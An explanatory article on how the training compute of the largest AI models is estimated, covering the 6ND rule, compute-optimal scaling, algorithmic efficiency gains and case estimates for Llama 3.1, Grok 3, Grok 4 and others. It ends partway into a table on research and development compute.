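# Training compute of the largest AI models and the effect of algorithmic efficiency gains

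## Training compute, efficiency gains and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. At that speed, it would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest models of the mid-2020s. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of such figures, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

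Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so forecasters and regulators use training compute as a measure of capability. The measure is imperfect because researchers keep finding better architectures, training methods and data, which let a later model match an earlier one with far fewer operations. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from under 2x a year to over 20x a year, partly because the data are limited and partly because people define an efficiency gain differently.

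### What a training run computes

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training then repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to the parameters. In the forward pass, the model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. An optimiser then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

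Pre-training repeats this cycle over a very large corpus, which for a large model contains trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or reasoner. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples or apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving already trained models and found that the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Their survey predates reasoning models, whose developers use much more reinforcement learning, so pre-training compute is no longer a reliable estimate of total training compute.

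For pre-training, a short rule gives the compute C:

C ≈ 6ND

Here D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the formula by counting operations. In the forward pass of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, nearly every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations in total. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4N, because the computer must calculate derivatives for each layer's parameters and also for its inputs, which it needs to continue the calculation to the previous layer. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

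In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, therefore takes about as much compute per training token as an ordinary "dense" model with 100 billion parameters.

The 6ND rule leaves out some operations, the largest of which is usually attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the ones before it. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the total, where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. At a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% for a text of 8,192 tokens and would add two thirds for a text of 131,072 tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues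 (2022) made a fuller count for older, short-context models at six sizes from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

### The scaling law and compute-optimal training

The same budget can pay for a big model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss L to this formula:

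L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of real text can't always be guessed. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. Theory doesn't give exact values for A, B, E, a and b, so they are estimated by fitting the formula to data.

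The first fit was faulty. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The Hoffmann team later confirmed that the original optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents added to the error. The correction changed the law's constants but not its form. With the new constants, doubling N cuts the parameter term by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the data term by about 22%.

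Training is compute-optimal when N and D give the lowest loss that the budget allows. The condition follows in two steps. Put D = C/(6N) into the formula, so that the loss depends on N alone, and set its derivative to zero. The result is

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

which means that at the best split, one per cent more parameters and one per cent more data would lower the loss by the same amount. The best N then grows as C^(b/(a+b)). With the corrected exponents that is C^0.51, close to a square root, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times larger and about 3.2 times more data.

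Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised using 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data for a tenfold increase in compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to how parameters were counted. The earlier team left out embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), which make up a large share of a very small model.

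A direct test supported the newer advice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the older Gopher, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and changed little except how they divided it between parameters and training tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

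Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become the usual rule of thumb. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit also gives about 20, whereas the faulty constants imply about 70. The best ratio can vary, though. In the simple case where both exponents are 0.35, it is (B/A)^(1/0.35), and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that a ratio of 20 then requires B to be about 2.85 times A. If B were twice as large, the best ratio would be about 145. Better data can also change the best ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which it was lower for a higher-quality corpus.

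A moderate departure from the optimal ratio raises the loss only slightly. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found 20 tokens per parameter to be near-optimal on another corpus, the Pile, and its curve for departures from that ratio implies that training on 80 raises the loss by about 1%. A developer who expects heavy use may accept that because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For a run of 10^26 FLOP, N is then the square root of 10^26/120, or about 0.9 trillion parameters, and D is about 18 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the projection by Hoffmann and colleagues of 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP for a model of 1 trillion parameters.

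The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.88 for such a model, only 0.06 above the floor E. This prediction extrapolates to at least a thousand times the compute of the runs used for the fit, so the second decimal is unreliable. It still shows how flat the curve becomes, since halving the remaining 0.06 would take roughly 50 times more compute if nothing else changed.

### Efficiency gain and effective compute

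Small differences in loss can thus correspond to very large differences in compute. Benchmark scores are also hard to compare, since a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may reflect a quite different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a knowledge test. Researchers therefore express an improvement as the increase in compute that would have produced the same gain.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) is an early and influential study of this kind. It took the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and tracked the least compute needed to match it in each later year. By 2019, that amount had fallen 44-fold.

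Davidson and colleagues define the efficiency gain of a new training method by comparing two models trained with the same compute, C, one using the old method and one using the new. C' is the estimated compute the old method would need to match the new model's performance. The efficiency gain, f, also called the compute-equivalent gain, is C'/C. If the old method would have needed five times the compute, f is 5. Both models should be compute-optimal, because a badly proportioned old model makes the new method look better than it is.

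The idea is easiest to see on a graph like those Epoch AI uses, with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The old method's performance is a line that rises from left to right, and a better method shifts that line to the left. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the efficiency gain. A gain of 3 is a shift of a little under half the distance that represents a tenfold increase in compute, and it means the new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same performance. The vertical distance between the lines shows how much performance improves at the same compute budget.

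Effective compute is f × C, where C is the actual training compute and f is the efficiency gain since a stated date or method. In a hypothetical case where methods improve by 3x each year for three years, the total gain is 27x. A run of 10^26 FLOP with the newest method is then equivalent to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with the method from three years earlier. The newest method could also match a 10^26 FLOP run of that older method with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2.7 × 10^27 figure is not the number of operations the chips performed, and it is meaningful only relative to the older method. Relative to the method from one year earlier, the same run is equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

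*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds efficiency gains into the scaling law by replacing N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially over time even when the real N and D stay fixed. Since C ≈ 6ND, effective compute grows by the product of the two gains. If better methods made each parameter worth 1.5 times as much after a year and each token worth twice as much, effective compute would triple.

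### Two assumptions behind the single figure

This arithmetic assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so that the horizontal gap between them is the same everywhere and a gain measured in a small experiment applies unchanged at 10^26 FLOP. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

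If the two methods' scaling curves are not parallel, the size of the efficiency gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. How many times less compute the new method needs to match an old model will differ from how many times more the old method needs to match a new one. Statistical studies still tend to assume parallel curves, partly because they lack an alternative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but assumes that the rate does not vary with scale because there are too few data to test this.

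The other assumption is that a single number can describe the gain. Learning to use a calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as training with five times the compute would, without improving its translation. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues warn against treating a gain on one benchmark as a general gain. The measured gain also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a sequence of models whose measured gain grows exponentially against one baseline but stays flat against another.

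Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, fits the definition poorly. It can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, but as Epoch AI points out, most of the gain comes from the larger model's outputs. A developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP cannot distil that model into a better one by spending another 10^25 FLOP. Because distillation makes existing performance levels reachable with less compute but does not raise the highest level attainable, f × C overstates what the method can achieve.

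### Compute outside the final run

Training compute covers the final run that produced the model and excludes the considerable compute used for earlier experiments. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, with the rest going to final runs and serving users. In a later comparison, Epoch AI finds that final runs made up a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Those are shares of spending, and the experiments' share of the actual FLOP is probably somewhat lower because experiments use the chips less fully than a final run does.

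Comparing models by training compute can give a different order than comparing them by total development compute, which includes experiments. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but its total development compute was likely higher, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow by about 80% in 2025. Training compute is the right measure for judging how capable a model is for its training budget, while total development compute is closer to what it takes to build such a model from scratch.

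Compute for answering users, or inference, is also separate. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token, a third of the 6N needed in training, but the number of tokens is large. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. If the 0.9-trillion-parameter model in the worked example had generated them all, a year of answers would have taken about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, two thirds of its training compute.

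## Compute estimates from model details and hardware

Outsiders who know a few facts about a training run can calculate its compute directly. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes the two methods that most estimates still use. The first counts the operations needed to train the model. The second calculates how many operations the chips could have done in the training time, then lowers that figure to account for utilisation, since chips never run at full speed. In *Estimation*, a guide to its model database, Epoch AI favours the first method when enough details are known, because the second usually involves a guess about utilisation.

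### Counting operations

For a dense model the count is one line. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and saw 15.6 trillion tokens in pre-training, so 6ND gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

According to the notes in Epoch AI's database *Compute-intensive models*, Meta's own paper states the same figure.

If a developer describes the network but gives no parameter count, Epoch AI estimates training compute layer by layer. A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m connections and takes about 2nm FLOP per token in the forward pass. Epoch AI adds up the FLOP for all layers, then multiplies the total by three to include the backward pass and by the number of tokens. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so it doubles the figures of developers who count them as one.

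D is the number of tokens the model processed, which can differ a lot from the size of the dataset. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on a 2026 reasoning model, gives both numbers. The model processed its 0.3 trillion tokens of mathematics more than five times on average, but only about half of its 8.1 trillion tokens of web text. Repeating some data and leaving some out roughly cancel in this case, with 29.2 trillion distinct tokens and 30 trillion processed, but there is no reason to expect that for other models.

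Errors in N, the number of active parameters, can be much larger because recent mixture-of-experts models are very sparse. Microsoft's base model has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for any one token. The active count gives 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP for 30 trillion tokens of pre-training. The total count gives 1.7 × 10^26, which is 28 times too high and would wrongly put the model among the largest ever trained. *UberWeb* (2026) correctly uses the active count for Trinity Large, an open model with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its 17 trillion tokens. An outsider who knows only a sparse model's total size has to guess the active share to use this method.

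### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates the hardware-based method with ImageGPT, a 2020 image model for which OpenAI reported the equivalent of about 2,500 days of computation on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. The V100 has a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. OpenAI didn't specify the number format or utilisation, so Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation. This gives 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

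Estimating compute from hardware requires the training time as well as the number of chips and their utilisation. For Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia reported the number of chips (up to 6,144 H100s) and the utilisation (41–42%), but not the training time. Epoch AI therefore counts operations instead, using the model's 9 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%, while Sevilla and colleagues had recommended 30% for language models. There is little evidence behind any such range. In a study of what drove the growth of training compute, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, which showed a slight upward trend. At the high end, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for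 Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, from a reported speed of 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 chips.

At the low end, Microsoft AI reports about 20% utilisation for its 2026 model, partly because the company gave up some speed to make every run exactly reproducible. Sparsity also contributed. When an earlier version of the model went from 192 experts to 512, with smaller matrices inside each and twice as many chips in the cluster, utilisation dropped from 22% to about 16%, and engineers then had to recover the loss. Sparsity therefore makes the usual utilisation figures less reliable, as well as making operations harder for outsiders to count.

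*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that two Chinese developers used 15–35% of their chips' peak speed in pre-training. This range is lower than Epoch AI's usual one because the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips.

Two conventions can also cause errors in these estimates. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results in the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. Microsoft AI leaves this recomputation out of its utilisation figure, as the definition requires. An older formula for the Megatron-LM training software, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* cites, counts it as a second forward pass and so has an 8 in place of the 6 in 6ND. An estimate that uses an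 achieved chip speed calculated this way is a third too high. Developers also normally measure utilisation while training is running, so an estimate from calendar time must subtract the hours lost to crashes, restarts and repeated work.

### Number precision

Chips do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 × 10^12 for 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so precision doesn't affect an operation count, but it does affect the hardware method. If the developer doesn't disclose the format, a wrong guess changes the estimate for an H100 run by a factor of two, and the error is larger for some older chips. For example, Epoch AI says the estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100, could change fourfold depending on the unknown number settings.

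A compute estimate also needs to pair a utilisation figure with the peak the developer used to calculate it. Microsoft AI did much of its training arithmetic in 8-bit but calculated its 20% utilisation from the 16-bit peak of its GB200 chips, 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Multiplying that 20% by an 8-bit peak would overestimate the compute. The peak itself can also be uncertain. Denain and Wu use the same 16-bit peak for the H800 as NVIDIA gives for the H100, but their 8-bit peak is 1,513 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a quarter lower than NVIDIA's figure for the H100.

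Epoch AI grades its estimates by their uncertainty. "Confident" means a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, "Likely" a factor of ten, and "Speculative" a factor of about 31. An estimate still counts as Confident if only the utilisation is unknown, because the typical range of 30–50% is much narrower than a factor of three.

### Two models checked both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta disclosed enough to apply both methods. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page that reproduces Meta's model card, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those hours would yield 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, reports utilisation between 38% and 43% depending on the stage of training, so the hardware estimate is 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 10–25% above the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from counting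 operations.

Attention explains part of the gap. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one training sequence of this model, about 9% more than 6ND gives for the 8,192 tokens in its example. Including attention raises the operation count to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The rest of the gap is probably time when Meta had the chips reserved but wasn't training on them, because the model card covers total chip time. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and used Epoch AI's 30–50% would have estimated 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes that count. They could more easily have gone wrong by using the wrong chip-hours, as the same card also gives a total of 39.3 million for three sizes of Llama.

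Microsoft's model is a more demanding test. Its operation count for pre-training, from above, is 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. For the hardware method, Microsoft AI reports that the run lost 51 hours to overhead, or 10% of its duration, so it lasted about 510 hours, of which 459 were productive. Then 8,192 chips × 459 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.20 utilisation comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 8% above the operation count, and attention, which Microsoft AI includes in its utilisation figure, should add about that much on the published architecture. The match is partly luck, since the 20% is rounded. Two later stages with another 3.55 trillion tokens bring the operation count to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP before any reinforcement learning.

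Without the disclosed utilisation, however, the hardware method would have greatly overestimated the compute. An assumed utilisation of 30–50% over the same 510 hours gives 1.1–1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.8 to 3 times the operation count. An error that large is about the limit for a Confident estimate, even though the chips, their number and the duration were all known.

### Grok 3

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. The dataset has no parameter or token count for it, so its compute cannot be estimated by counting operations. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP is instead based on its training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much as Grok 2.

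A hardware calculation gives a lower number than Epoch AI's figure. If 100,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they did about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what would have to change in this calculation to reach Epoch AI's figure.

| Route to an estimate for Grok 3 | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s, 3 months, 40% of the 16-bit peak | 3.1 × 10^26 |
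| The same, but for 4.5 months | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| The same 3 months, but at 60% of the 16-bit peak | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| The same 3 months, but at 30% of the 8-bit peak | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 10 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^26 |

Of the three changes, a longer run and 8-bit training are both plausible, but 60% utilisation at 16-bit precision is hard to believe, given that Meta reached 38–43% on a cluster a sixth of the size.

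The last row of the table concerns the multiplier, which may be 10 rather than 15. Tom's Hardware quotes Elon Musk, xAI's founder, as saying that Grok 3 had finished pre-training with 10 times the compute of Grok 2. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure of 2.96 × 10^25 for Grok 2 by 10 gives almost exactly the result of the plain calculation. Musk was speaking only of pre-training, so both multipliers could be correct if xAI did much more training afterward, but they could equally be rough round numbers.

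The agreement is limited evidence because the Grok 2 estimate is itself uncertain. Epoch AI derived it from xAI's comparisons of Grok 2 with GPT-4 and Grok 3, so it is not independent of the Grok 3 figure. The GPT-4 figure is also an outside estimate, with a 90% interval from 8 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The hardware estimate is more reliable, and it suggests a figure nearer 3 × 10^26 unless the run was unusually long or used 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI rates its Grok 3 figure Confident, and a difference of a factor of 1.5 is well within the range of error that rating allows.

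### Why reinforcement learning breaks the formula

Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Both direct methods of estimating training compute become less reliable when the reinforcement learning stage is large.

The trouble for operation counting is that 6ND assumes the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write it. Generating G tokens takes about 2NG FLOP. If the developer then trains the model once on a share u of those tokens, that takes a further 6NuG, and the total is

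C ≈ 2NG(1 + 3u)

This is 8NG when the model trains on everything it writes and 3.5NG when it trains on a quarter of it. The share can be low because the model learns little from many answers. Microsoft AI's system first makes 16 attempts at each problem. It makes 128 more if the success rate is within a set range, and otherwise abandons the problem. A count based on the tokens used for training would miss the attempts at abandoned problems.

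The difficulty with the hardware method is utilisation. In pre-training, a chip loads a set of parameters from memory and applies them to thousands of tokens at once, since the whole text is known in advance. When writing an answer, a model can produce only one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the parameters again at every step, and does very little arithmetic with them each time. Generating many answers at once lets them share each read, but each unfinished answer needs memory for its own earlier tokens. In Microsoft's runs, an answer could reach 128,000 tokens, and the company says this memory is the main bottleneck for long single answers.

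In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement-learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips only generated text, and the other 768 updated the model. If, for illustration, the model trained once on every token it generated and both groups processed tokens at the same rate, the updating chips did three times as much arithmetic in total (6N FLOP per token against 2N). Since there were fewer than a fifth as many of them, each did 16 times as much arithmetic as a generating chip. If the updating chips ran at 20% utilisation, as they did in pre-training, average utilisation across the job would be about 4%. If some answers were discarded before training, the average would be higher, because the generating chips would have done more arithmetic for the same number of updates.

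This is in line with the low values that Denain and Wu assume, although their article gives a range of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric means of these ranges imply that an hour of chip time in reinforcement learning yields between a seventh and a little under half as much FLOP as an hour of pre-training. When a company says that it used "ten times the compute" on reinforcement learning, it may mean ten times the chip time or ten times the FLOP.

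Compute estimates also depend on which training runs they include. Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models (for science and mathematics, for agentic coding, and for helpfulness and safety), trained a single model on their outputs, and finished with a short further round of reinforcement learning. Defining training compute as the final run leaves it unclear whether the specialists belong in the total. Excluding them would omit most of the effort that gave the released model its reasoning ability. Epoch AI raises the same problem for synthetic data, where a larger model may generate the training text for a smaller one. Its database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column when the developer describes a stage as fine-tuning, so a headline figure can leave out some later training.

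### Grok 4

In an analysis of what Grok 4's training consumed, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours. Together with Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, this implies a utilisation. At the 16-bit peak, 246 million hours would yield

246 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP

and 5 × 10^26 is 57% of that. This is above Epoch AI's own typical range and above the 49% of the first LLaMA, for a run that by xAI's account included an unusual amount of inefficient reinforcement learning. It is not a believable number for 16-bit training.

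Epoch AI scaled up Grok 4's chip-hours from what it knew of Grok 3's training, with assumptions about how much xAI had expanded it, and does not itself claim 57% utilisation. It says that both the FLOP and the chip-hours rest largely on public statements by xAI that are often vague. The mismatch between the two figures probably comes from the Grok 3 estimates. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the database's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 would need about 261 million H100-hours, more than Epoch AI estimates for all of Grok 4's training.

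As with Grok 3, 8-bit arithmetic would resolve the discrepancy, since 5 × 10^26 FLOP is only 29% of what the same chip-hours would yield at the 8-bit peak. Otherwise, at least one of the two figures is wrong. If the chip-hours are right and the arithmetic was 16-bit, utilisation of 30–50% gives 2.6–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or less if reinforcement learning took up much of the time.

The chip-hours are also open to question. xAI's launch slides indicated that Grok 4 received the same amount of pre-training as Grok 3. On the plain calculation for Grok 3, that is 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and 216 million H100-hours, which would leave only 30 million of Epoch AI's 246 million hours for reinforcement learning and put the total barely above 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If reinforcement learning instead took as much chip time as pre-training, the two together would need 432 million H100-hours, 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate.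 The total would then be 3.5–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP with the relative efficiencies implied by Denain and Wu's ranges, or 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP if equal chip time were treated as equal FLOP.

A range of about 3 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP seems reasonable for both Grok 3 and Grok 4. All of these calculations put both models above 10^26 FLOP, but they don't establish how much more compute Grok 4 used, because the uncertainty about each model is bigger than the likely difference between them. Epoch AI's figures for the electricity (310 gigawatt-hours) and cost ($490 million) of training Grok 4 don't help narrow the range, because it calculated both from the same 246 million hours.

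## Compute estimates for models whose makers disclose little

For Grok 3 and Grok 4, xAI disclosed the size of its cluster and a few ratios between models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no parameter count, token count or chip-hours for most of their recent models, so outsiders must estimate compute from the training cost, the model's performance or the number of chips the developer had. These estimates have much wider ranges than those from an operation count.

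### Stated cost

In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduces. A cost converts to compute through the price of chip time:

C = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, those hours yield 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

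None of the inputs is known precisely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid an effective $1.50–2.50 per H100-hour in 2024, below the usual rental rate because of multi-year discounts and cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. If "a few tens of millions" means $20–60 million and utilisation was 30–50%, the estimate ranges from 0.9 to 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The vague wording contributes a factor of three to that range, more than price or utilisation. Epoch AI's range for the model is slightly higher, at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, with a central figure of 3.4 × 10^25. Anthropic's other remark implies the same upper limit as Epoch AI's range.

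A stated cost may also omit some of the training or include other expenses. The true training compute is higher than the cost implies if Anthropic built the model on an earlier base and counted only the new work, and lower if it included failed runs or staff. The method works better when the exact cost is known. For Mistral Large, a 2024 French model, Epoch AI combined a known training cost with the rates of the chip-rental company Scaleway and estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

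### Imputation from benchmark scores

When a developer gives no cost either, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from performance. It collects benchmark scores for models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Because methods improve over time, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This gave 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

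To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The test had only seven data points, and five of the estimates were too high. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient Chinese mixture-of-experts model, which the method put at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An unusually efficient model scores well for its compute, so the method overestimates that compute.

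The error also grows as a benchmark nears its maximum. In its simplest form, the S-shaped curve is

S = 1/(1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where S is the score, m sets the midpoint and k the steepness. A small error ΔS in the score shifts log C by ΔS/(kS(1 − S)). That shift is about five times larger at a score of 95% than at 50%, so a benchmark that most new models nearly max out says little about their compute.

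These estimates are circular when used to measure software progress. An efficiency gain, C'/C, compares the compute the older method would have needed with the compute actually used. Imputation takes C' from the curve of the reference models and records it as C, so the ratio is always 1, whatever the developer achieved. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of the reference models, the database will show 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A researcher analysing the data would then find three times the actual compute and no software progress. Epoch AI's choice of efficient reference models reduces this bias, but it requires assuming how efficient the undisclosed models were, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

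Epoch AI did not impute a training compute figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithmic progress would have made the result too high. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose benchmark scores depend partly on the compute they use when answering.

When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI can often only rank a model's training compute relative to that of other models. It lists OpenAI's video model Sora as above 10^25 FLOP because viewers preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25, and because OpenAI had more chips. It infers the compute of Claude Opus 4 through a chain of guesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4, so Opus 4 probably used 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's single estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, which it rates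 as speculative, is towards the top of that range.

### Available hardware

A developer's total stock of chips limits how much compute any of its training runs can use. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity as electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Excluding cooling and other facility losses, an H100 uses about 1,450 watts of data-centre power and a newer GB200 about 2,090, but the GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. So 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and estimates a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25–2.19 million). A separate calculation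 from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

The evidence for other developers is weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but press reports put its cloud spending for the year at only 42% of OpenAI's. The gap could be explained if Anthropic used cheaper chips or added much of its capacity late in the year.

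A developer can use only part of this stock for one run. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, and final runs get only part of the research share. Denain and Wu estimated how much at three companies:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
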